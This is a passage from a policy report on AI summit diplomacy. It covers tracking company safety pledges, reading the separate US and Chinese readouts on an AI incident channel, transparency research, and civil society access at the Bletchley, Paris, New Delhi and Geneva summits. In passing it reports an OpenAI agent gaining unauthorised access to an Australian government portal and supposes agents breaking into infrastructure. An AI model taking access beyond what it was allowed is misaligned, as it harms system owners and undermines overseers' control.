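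British politics gives this view some support. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. No law had followed by August 2026, when Narayan defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In October the British institute, AISI, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

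It is harder to show that the pledges caused the delay. TIME attributed the delay to Britain's wish to stay close to the Trump administration, which would have discouraged a law even without the Seoul commitments. When Computer Weekly asked the ministry in 2024 whether voluntary pledges were enough, a spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". So officials do use pledges to deflect the question, though they might have found another answer without them.

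Each reading fits some of the companies. Pledges had the most effect on the leading developers, which have reputations to protect, safety staff, and close scrutiny from reporters and campaigners. They had little effect on the six companies that never published a framework and received hardly any attention for it. An F from a small non-profit is not much of a penalty for a company few people are watching. Hosts can change this by making sure someone checks every signatory, including the obscure ones.

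### What to settle before the announcement

The host should name a person or office to collect the evidence and publish the result. The host government is a poor choice because no government likes to embarrass its own leading company. When the Seoul deadline arrived at the Paris summit, one of the missing frameworks was that of Mistral, a French company. A university group could do the job at modest cost, given that four researchers scored sixteen companies for the White House study.

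The owner needs a deadline for company reports and a standard format for them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, which would be 22 December 2027 for a pledge announced at the close of the Geneva summit. They point to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each one, and every signatory could fill in the same table. The owner should also ask companies that have revised a safety policy to publish the old and new wording together, with the reason for the change.

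The public report should have a row for every signatory, marked "nothing received" if the signatory sent nothing. Companies should see their rows two weeks before publication and be able to correct facts, but not scores. If a company can't publish its evidence for security reasons, the owner can record that a named government body has seen it.

Finally, the host should get the next host to reserve an hour at its summit for reviewing the commitments. Velasco and colleagues propose interim meetings to track earlier commitments, which would help, but ministers and reporters are more likely to notice an hour on the main programme. A chief executive could answer questions on the company's row, with the scorer in the room, at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates.

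Companies should accept these terms in writing before they appear on the list. Some will drop out, and the host will have fewer names to announce. The host can partly make up for this by reading out two lists on the day, one of companies that have already published what the pledge requires and one of those that still have to.

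## Reporting on talks between rival governments

Two governments that would not sign the same text can still use a summit to talk. Leaders or officials meet in private, and afterwards each government publishes its own readout. The United States and China have discussed AI this way since 2024. Their talks are separate from the AI summit series, but two of the leaders' meetings took place alongside Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summits, in Lima and Shenzhen.

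### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, supported by several science, industry and internet agencies. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

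Both governments called the discussion constructive. Washington said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither announced an agreement, so outsiders learned mainly which points each government wanted its own public to know it had raised.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set out no way to check compliance, but both governments published the point, so neither can easily deny agreeing to it later.

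China's account of an August 2024 meeting between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, pointed to a second round of the Geneva talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but none followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. The change of American president in January 2025 is probably part of the reason.

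### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 but signed nothing on it. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answering a question, said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reported. In July China was still deciding which officials to send, and wanted technical rather than political talks. The two governments discussed AI in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, as part of their trade negotiations. Despite China's earlier preference, politicians led both sides, Bessent for the United States and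 the vice-premier He Lifeng for China.

That Sunday, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, noted that Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was just as brief.

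### What became of the notification proposal

China accepted some version of the proposal within a week. The wording changed several times along the way.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent, in New York | The US has proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security |
| 20–21 September | Xinhua, on the same talks | Discussion of issues "relating to AI" |
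| 24 September | China's Commerce Ministry | The "first dialogue on AI" under the trade talks |
| 25–26 September | Both governments, after the Washington summit | Agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents |
| 10 November | Bessent, in a New York speech | Agreement on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents |

The change from "notification" to "communication" could matter a great deal. A government that has promised to notify another breaks its word by keeping an incident quiet, but agreeing to a communication channel doesn't oblige it to report anything. Bessent's November description, reported by Reuters in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), suggests that Washington still expected to be told about incidents, though the published Chinese sentence doesn't go that far.

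The two governments also left out the qualification about national security and did not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it meant a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer the line at each end. Deciding who would answer is hard because the AI talks run through the trade negotiators, and a treasury secretary is unlikely to be the first to hear that an AI agent has broken into a power company. The two militaries are also working on their own crisis agreement, so officials would have to know which line to use.

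The governments still had to settle the details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. It described the channel as one for major AI emergencies, a narrower scope than the "incidents" in the September texts.

### Two readouts of one summit

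Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September, and by the 26th both governments had published lists of outcomes, the American one as a White House fact sheet. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, and Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) carries Xinhua's summary of the Chinese list. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the American items on coal and North Korea. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports the American item on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and weapons.

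| Subject | White House | Chinese government | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue | Agreed |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Agreed, with a slightly different deadline |
| Incidents | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" | The same, apart from the tense | Agreed, and probably drafted together |
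| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout | Claimed by one side |
| Rare earths | Continued work on American concerns about supply | Not in Xinhua's summary | Discussed, perhaps not settled |
| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not in Xinhua's summary | Possibly agreed, but China has not promised it in public |
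| North Korea | Discussed | Not in Xinhua's summary | Probably raised, result unknown |

Shared phrases are the strongest evidence of agreement. Two governments writing in different languages rarely produce the same sentence by chance, so officials had probably agreed on the sentence about incidents beforehand. Small changes in a shared phrase can also show who asked for what. In May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both lists had "respect" before those words. Chinese officials often use the phrase "mutual respect", so they probably asked for the addition.

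Readers can easily make too much of a phrase that one government seems to borrow from another. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), published in May by the consultancy The Asia Group, took the White House's use of "constructive strategic stability" as a sign that Trump's officials were adopting Xi's view of the relationship. But a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) points out that Washington had been using "strategic stability" since February. China may have taken the American term and added "constructive."

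An item that appears in only one government's readout is that government's claim. In May, according to The Asia Group, only the White House mentioned the denuclearisation of North Korea, and only the Chinese accounts mentioned Taiwan and Ukraine. These items show what each government wanted to be seen discussing. Sometimes the other government partly responds to a claim. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, but kept using "artificial intelligence". The ministry avoided contradicting Trump in public without confirming that Xi had agreed to anything.

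Verbs need the closest attention. "Agreed" commits both governments, while "discussed" and "exchanged views" show only that a subject came up. "Pointed out" and "stressed" report one person's position. For example, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi "pointed out" that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, but the passage does not commit Trump to anything.

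A single government can use both kinds of verb in one statement. After the New York talks, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had "reached multiple points of consensus" on a list of trade matters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On AI, the ministry said only that they had "held" a dialogue, which showed that China was not yet ready to announce anything on the subject. But an analyst quoted in the Associated Press report from New York had already called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome", although Bessent had described it only as a proposal.

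### What silence can show

Silence is harder to interpret because governments have many reasons to leave things out. Xinhua's vague line about New York could have meant that China had rejected the American proposal, that He Lifeng needed Xi's approval, or that Beijing wanted Xi to announce the result himself. China confirmed a channel within a week, so the silence did not mean a final refusal.

How much a reader should infer depends on whether the government would have wanted to announce an agreement. Suppose there is an even chance that two governments agreed on something, and that neither would announce an agreement that did not exist. If the agreement would be popular at home, a government might announce it 90% of the time. After silence, the chance that there was an agreement is

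(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If a government would announce an embarrassing agreement only 40% of the time, there is still a 38% chance that one exists when it says nothing. China's omission of rare earths in May looks more like this case. The Asia Group thought Beijing might want to keep its flexibility and leverage, which it could do whether or not it had privately promised to ship more.

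A subject's absence from a government's public account of talks doesn't prove that nobody raised it. In May, Xi's officials called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, so its absence from the White House fact sheet is hardly evidence that Xi didn't bring it up. The omission does show that the government has made no public promise on the subject and so can't be accused of breaking one. An omission is also more informative in a long list than in a brief news report, and Xinhua's summary of the Washington outcomes was detailed enough to mention two giant pandas going to the Atlanta zoo.

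### Shenzhen: opposed in public

The leaders' public positions were further apart in November. In a speech at the APEC meeting, Trump said superintelligence was almost entirely good but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) fairly presented these as contrasting approaches.

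The next day Bessent gave the American broadcaster CNBC a different impression of the private meeting. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes a passage from Xinhua's account, in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control, without mentioning the military.

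By the method above, the evidence from Shenzhen is weaker than the Lima statement of 2024. In Lima, both governments reported the same narrow commitment on nuclear weapons. For Shenzhen, an American minister claimed a much broader commitment. A Chinese report described one leader's general view, which is compatible with the American claim but is not the same commitment.

### The case for separate readouts

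A joint text in September would have had to name the technology. Trump wanted to call it "super intelligence" and China didn't, so officials could have spent days on the wording. Instead, the governments issued separate readouts, in which each used its own term and announced the same channel.

Private talks also let a government change its mind without retreating in public. Xinhua had described the New York talks so vaguely that Beijing could have rejected the American proposal without telling its own public about it. Bessent gave up some of that protection by announcing the proposal, since a refusal would then have embarrassed him. Trump could accept the channel and still tell reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. A channel for incidents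 is consistent with both remarks, although a signed declaration on cooperation might not have been.

This kind of contact also seems able to continue during a dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and spying allegations involving the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia were in the news. The leaders still met for an hour, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described hand-holding and a brief hug. The two navies held safety talks in Shanghai that same week, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If the governments had planned a signing ceremony, either could have cancelled it in protest.

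The AI talks lapsed after the 2024 Geneva meeting, even though the governments had separate readouts, a private channel and the prospect of a second round. This format requires so little of governments that they can stop talking as easily as they can continue. Trump's and Xi's wish to get along probably helped the 2026 talks more than the way the two sides reported them did.

### The case against

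Other countries are affected by what the two powers agree, but often can't tell what that is. In June 2026 an agent built by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia cannot tell from the September texts whether Washington and Beijing would discuss such an incident, or whether anyone would pass the information on.

The claimed agreement on military AI is a more serious example. In February 2026 both the United States and China declined to endorse the A Coruña principles, which covered human responsibility for weapons that use AI. Nine months later the governments that had endorsed the principles heard in a television interview that the two powers had agreed to something similar. Those governments have no text to compare with their own, and no grounds to complain if either power ignores the agreement.

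Each side may also leave with a different understanding of the deal, as Jimmy Carter and Menachem Begin did over Israeli settlements. Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He said first that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. An air defence system that chooses its own targets would break the first rule but not necessarily the second. Chinese generals may well understand the agreement differently from either version.

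Rival press accounts are an old problem, but after the 1986 Reykjavik summit the two governments' secret transcripts at least turned out to match. Nobody outside the two governments can compare the records for Shenzhen. Supporters of private talks can fairly argue that a vague understanding between rivals is better than none when it concerns a general wish to keep humans in control, since a misunderstanding there may do no harm for years. That argument is much weaker for an incident channel, which officials would have to use within hours. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

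The two governments could reduce these risks without signing anything. They could agree on the exact wording of the sentences that state what they agreed, as they seem to have done for the channel in September, and print those sentences in both readouts. For the channel, the sentences should define an incident, name the office at each end and set a time limit for a first message. Interpreters from both sides could compare notes before the leaders leave the building. Each government could then present everything else as it liked.

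### What unofficial dialogues add

Experts from the two countries, often including former officials, also meet without their governments. Because they can't commit their governments to anything, they can do things that are awkward for diplomats, such as signing a joint text. In October 2025, a dialogue on the digital economy ended in a consensus document, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). Both sides accepted that AI poses risks no country can handle alone, while Trump and Xi, meeting in South Korea, were still negotiating over tariffs.

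Experts can also work out definitions. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a round of talks in which participants compared their understanding of "loss of control" and rehearsed two scenarios, one about threats from non-state actors and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on the Lima statement. The September texts lack agreed definitions of this kind, and an official who has already seen the experts' version has less to negotiate.

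Ideas from these meetings may reach governments. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping US-China agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, including joint exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. The governments' incident channel closely resembles her proposal, although officials could easily have thought of it themselves after the hacking incidents of 2026. The clearest benefit of the expert dialogues is continuity, because they went on during the two years when the governments held no official talks on AI.

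## Keeping the trust of people outside the room

People outside a summit decide both whether to accept what the governments agreed and whether to trust the governments and companies involved, and they may do one without the other. A trade union official may have no objection to a declaration on AI in schools but suspect that technology companies shaped it. A voter may trust a minister but dislike the text the minister endorsed.

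Openness could improve both judgements, as de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) explain in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*. People who can watch officials at work have less reason to suspect them. Hearing the arguments may persuade people, or at least make them respect the other side, and many regard openness as fair in itself. But viewers may also dislike what they see. Surgeons feared that proposed cameras in British operating theatres would make patients lose faith in them by showing that they often worked to loud rock music. Viewers who cannot act on what they learn may end up more frustrated than if they had known nothing.

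Officials also adapt to being watched. After the EU brought television cameras into ministers' meetings, the European commissioner Margot Wallström joked that "we are gaining weight", because long private lunches were now held before the meetings. Sweden has had a constitutional right to see official documents since the 18th century, and its officials have learned to settle delicate matters orally. A commission investigating how far officially neutral Sweden had cooperated with NATO during the Cold War had to go to London for some of the most important papers.

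### Cameras or reasons

De Fine Licht and Naurin describe an experiment in which upper secondary students read about a school conference. In it, student and teacher representatives met the principal to decide the rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints against teachers. The researchers randomly gave each student one of five versions, then asked how fair the procedure had been.

| Version | What the students read | How fair they thought it was |
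|---|---|---|
| Closed, no reasons | The decisions only | Less fair than all the other versions |
| Closed, with reasons | The decisions, and the representatives' explanation afterwards | About the same as the next two |
| Web camera, no extract | As above, and that students could watch online | About the same |
| Web camera, bargaining | As above, with a scene of demands and threats | About the same |
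| Web camera, reasoned debate | As above, with a scene of people weighing each other's arguments | Fairer than both closed versions and the camera with no extract |

Once students had the reasons for a decision, being able to watch it being made added nothing measurable. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) conclude that decision-makers can gain a good deal of acceptance just by explaining a closed decision carefully afterwards. Opening the process improves on that only if viewers see respectful, reasoned argument. The 2014 version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, calls the common belief in a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy "naïve".

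Sherpas trade one phrase for another, so footage from the drafting room would probably resemble the bargaining scene. Going by this evidence, the host would gain as much trust from a good written explanation as from that footage, and the sherpas would stay free to make concessions. A public panel of scientists looks more like the reasoned debate, and is worth broadcasting.

The other early experiment had the opposite result. Ordinary citizens read a newspaper article about a health authority that stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some articles said that doctors had made the decision and others that politicians had, with or without the advice of a citizens' panel, and some described the decision more favourably than others. The control group, which learned only what the authority had decided, had the most trust in health care institutions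 afterwards, significantly more even than people who read a favourable account of public participation.

De Fine Licht and Naurin think that spelling out the procedure made readers uncomfortable by drawing attention to a trade-off between values that most people refuse to compare, such as health and money. De Fine Licht later developed the idea in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), and argues there that openness does less good in decisions that involve life, death or well-being.

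The two experiments also measured different things, since the students judged a procedure and the citizens said how much they trusted institutions. A host that published a full account of its methods could therefore convince people that the methods were fair and still reduce their trust in the governments that used them.

This could easily happen with AI. If governments agreed on how much risk of a disaster they would tolerate from a new model, they would have to weigh possible deaths against economic benefits to explain the decision honestly. Some readers would trust the governments less for having made that calculation. The governments should publish the explanation anyway, because those readers would be among the people bearing the risk. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that a loss of trust can be good when openness has exposed misconduct.

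### Who tells people that a process was open

Few people will read a summit's documents, so most will hear from someone else whether it was open. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht tested how much this matters with 1,099 participants. People who believed a decision had been made openly thought the procedure was fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But that impression came largely from cues, such as statements by outsiders, and much less from how open the process was. Actual openness had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision.

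Campaigners and reporters have a lot of influence over whether people outside the room trust a summit. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports a survey experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries on their views of five international organisations. Statements by national governments and civil society groups changed those views more than the organisations' own statements did. A campaign group that confirms or denies a summit's openness will probably persuade more people than the summit's own secretariat praising it.

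This finding might also tempt a host to look for a friendly organisation to vouch for a summit that was hardly open at all. That would work only until someone published what had been left out. In *Do We Really Care Who Opened the Door?*, a master's thesis, Mackeviciute (2019) asked 151 Americans and then 240 Lithuanians about a city council's decision. Participants who learned that the information had leaked thought the decision less legitimate, and tended to find the procedure unfair and the council untrustworthy. Voluntary disclosure did not improve their view of the council. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a host who publishes the reasons for a text is more likely to avoid a loss of trust than to win admiration.

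Other research supports modest expectations of transparency. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 25 years of work on government transparency and report that its effects are often limited and vary with the policy area and the citizens concerned. De Fine Licht's dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, brings together her five experiments and finds that giving people the reasons for a decision can increase acceptance as much as fuller openness does, or more.

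### Seats for civil society

Climate conferences admit far more outsiders than AI summits do. In 2011, 1,490 organisations had observer status at the UN climate talks, and 70% of national delegations included someone from civil society. For *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (2013), Bernauer and Gampfer ran three experiments to test what the public thinks of this involvement. They recruited a large international group through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Gampfer has summarised the results.

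In one experiment, participants chose a five-person delegation for their own country, and most picked officials and civil society representatives in roughly equal numbers. Reminding them beforehand that talks should be representative, or that they should be effective, made no difference.

In another experiment, half the participants saw a delegation of officials only, and the other half saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two halves gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and the chance of a good agreement, though people somewhat distrusted the business representatives.

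The ratings moved only when the researchers announced a change. Participants who rated the mixed delegation and then read that civil society would lose its places the next year lowered their ratings sharply. Those who saw civil society join an all-official delegation raised theirs substantially. The method may explain part of this, because asking people to rate the talks again right after announcing a change strongly hints that the change should matter.

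If the effect is real, it matters for a summit series that changes hosts every time. The public may hardly care whether a summit includes campaigners, but it may object when a host removes them. Geneva follows a summit that promoted itself as open, so having fewer civil society guests there could look like a step back even if they had more influence. But Gampfer acknowledges that civil society groups may promote their own narrow interests, and that adding parties to a negotiation can make agreement harder.

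### Complaints about Bletchley and Paris

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit. According to the text reprinted by the news site NEN, they called the summit "a closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They also objected that the agenda's focus on distant risks from frontier AI took attention from people whom an algorithm had already fired or wrongly profiled for a loan.

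The British government answered that it wanted a "small, but focused group" and that civil society was part of it. The guest list included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The signatories had called the government's choice "selective and limited", but had not claimed that civil society was absent. The summit had about 100 participants, and a seat for every signatory would have doubled its size. Since the government had to choose whom to invite, the useful complaint was that it had chosen alone.

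The complaint about the agenda now looks weaker. An article in The Conversation criticised the focus on extinction, but concluded after the summit that worries about the agenda had been "somewhat misplaced", because the Bletchley Declaration also covered human rights, fairness and privacy. The article still called for wide public deliberation on how to rank these values. It also said that Sunak's interview of almost an hour with Elon Musk had strengthened the impression that technology companies were over-represented.

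Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated the letter. Writing in the Deccan Herald (2026) after the New Delhi summit, Tennison called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but also the closest the series had come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. Only a few civil society groups had joined the roundtables, but Tennison saw their influence in the chair's summary. Tennison had criticised Bletchley, the smallest summit, but came to rate it above two much larger ones. People who favour small groups can fairly cite this, though the summits differed in much more than size.

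Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), compared the Paris summit to the Olympic Games, which countries are proud to host although they seldom recover the cost. The French hosts stressed inclusion, but civil society groups had great difficulty getting tickets. Governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and wrote the final statement without outside input.

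Komaitis went on to say that such summits are not designed to produce anything of value, which is too strong. Governments and philanthropists used the Paris summit to launch Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI, with €400 million over five years, though that €80 million a year is very little beside the industry's spending, as Tennison complained. France's record on participation was also better than the ticket problem suggests. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders sat on the steering committee and working groups that prepared the event, though with uneven effect. Tennison credited France with a "genuine attempt" to gather views from around the world.

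### Open doors in New Delhi

India opened its summit to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, half the official figure. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that opening the summit was part of an effort to democratise it and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The claim deserves some credit, since even the lower figure is 3,000 times the attendance at Bletchley, and many of the visitors were young engineers who would never have been invited to an event for ministers.

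Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not admit civil society on the day Narendra Modi spoke, with heads of state and chief executives present. Although they had organised a side event for more than 400 people in New Delhi, and so had a place in the process themselves, they write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They accept that India gave civil society more room than earlier hosts had, but object that little of what people said there reached the officials making decisions.

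Alanoca and Okolo (2026) add practical complaints in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* The summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel, where former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of civil society, was in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

Both sides can be right, because attending a summit, influencing its decisions and learning the reasons for them are separate things.

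| Summit | Who could attend | Outsiders' part in decisions | What the public learned of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | About 100 invited guests | A few joined the roundtables; governments wrote the Declaration | Summaries of the discussions, but not why governments softened the Declaration |
| Paris | Over 1,000, with tickets hard to get | Steering committee and working groups beforehand; governments wrote the statement | Britain's short explanation for not signing |
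| New Delhi | 300,000 to 600,000, but few on the leaders' day | Working groups and submissions beforehand; governments wrote the Declaration | Working groups' results, but little about the Declaration itself |

The last column needs the least space and money, and the school experiment suggests that it increases public acceptance the most. Yet the summits differ least in that column. A student who spent five days at the New Delhi fair learned no more than anyone at home about why the Declaration never mentions safety. India could have explained the omission in a paragraph. Perhaps some governments would have refused to sign a text that used the word, or perhaps India thought that earlier summits had covered the subject. Either reason would have annoyed some readers, but they could have argued with India's actual position.

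### What hosts have tried

Outside groups filled some of the gap at Bletchley with the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere in Britain. The think tank CLTR sent people to both the summit and the Fringe. According to its *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, the Fringe covered subjects that the summit had left out, such as the future of work, and the speakers agreed more about risks and policies than the rivalry between the events implied. The Fringe widened the public discussion that week, but ministers could ignore it, and CLTR did not report any effect on the Declaration, which governments had already drafted.

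Connected by Data also brought 11 members of the public to follow the events and give their own verdict on AI, with recommendations. A panel this small can work through a subject in depth, but it is a poor guide to national opinion. If one person in ten holds a certain view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of 11 includes nobody who holds it is

0.9^11 ≈ 31%.

A panel of 50 would miss such a view less than 1% of the time. Members of a small panel can still ask questions that experts have stopped asking, as long as a minister has agreed to answer them.

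Side events have grown since then, and Alanoca and Okolo describe them as increasingly formal meeting places for people the main programme leaves out. This helps those who attend, but it may also suit a host who would rather keep critics off the main stage. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and civil society discuss the same question together. Bletchley's roundtables came closest to this, and they are the only case in which a campaigner has identified civil society's influence in a published summit document.

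Consultation before a summit can reach many more people, but its effects are hard to see. The comparison of drafts of the Paris statement shows almost no changes after 30 January 2025, so any outside influence came earlier. India held consultations eight months before its summit and published its working groups' results, and its Declaration refers to some of what the groups produced. But no one can trace a suggestion from a member of the public to a specific sentence.

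Consulting people and then appearing to ignore them can do harm. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite evidence from experiments and surveys that people react worse to having a voice with little influence than to having no voice at all. A host should therefore run a consultation only if it has time to use the answers. It can then group the submissions into the main proposals and publish whether governments adopted, changed or rejected each one, and why. It could also say at the start which parts of the text are still open. People who know that the title and main themes are already settled will waste less effort on them and have less reason to feel deceived.

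### Measuring trust at a summit

These experiments all dealt with schools, health care, city councils, climate talks or international organisations, and none tested an AI summit. The nearest real-world evidence comes from leaders' foreign visits. Political scientists matched 86 visits with Gallup polls already under way and compared the answers of 32,456 people interviewed just before or just after the first day of a visit. Approval of the visiting leader's performance rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points and stayed higher for weeks. The rise was larger when the news media covered the leader's public events. The host country's leader gained no significant popularity, which is relevant to governments that hope a summit will help them at home.

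Rhee, Crabtree and Horiuchi (2021) argue in *Perceived Motives of Public Diplomacy Influence Foreign Public Opinion* that the benefit of public diplomacy shrinks, and may vanish, once foreign citizens become suspicious of the motives behind it. The Gallup question was about leaders, so a friendly visit might raise approval of a president without persuading anyone that the agreement was good.

A host that copied this design to poll its own public before and after the summit would need a much larger sample than an ordinary poll uses. With 1,000 people interviewed each time, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 points, nearly twice the average effect of a visit. The host would need roughly 7,400 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.3 points. The researchers could detect such a small effect because they pooled many visits, with fewer than 400 people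 for each.

A randomised survey after the summit would answer the more useful question of how giving reasons and showing debate affect public acceptance and trust. The host, or preferably a university, could show one group the Declaration alone, a second group the Declaration with the governments' reasons, and a third group both, plus an extract from a public debate. Everyone would then say whether they accepted the text and, separately, whether they trusted the governments that endorsed it. If the reasons raised acceptance but lowered trust, as the school and health experiments suggest they could, the next host would know which of the two it was giving up when it decided whether to publish reasons.

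## A communications plan for an AI summit

The Geneva summit of 21 and 22 June 2027 will be the first in the series without a meeting of heads of government. Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI, along with representatives of the earlier hosts. The Swiss news site cash (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, presented this as a way to have "concrete" discussions. According to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*, Switzerland chose this format because of cost.

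### What Switzerland has announced

The main event should cost about six million francs, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, wants companies to pay part of it. The Council has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", back-to-back with the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

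Rösti wants a joint Declaration, but he told an industry forum in September that he did not want to promise too much or negotiate anything unfinished, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). He also told the forum that the summit should above all show how attractive Switzerland is to AI companies, and that progress in international cooperation came second. He would leave companies to set most of the standards for trustworthy AI.

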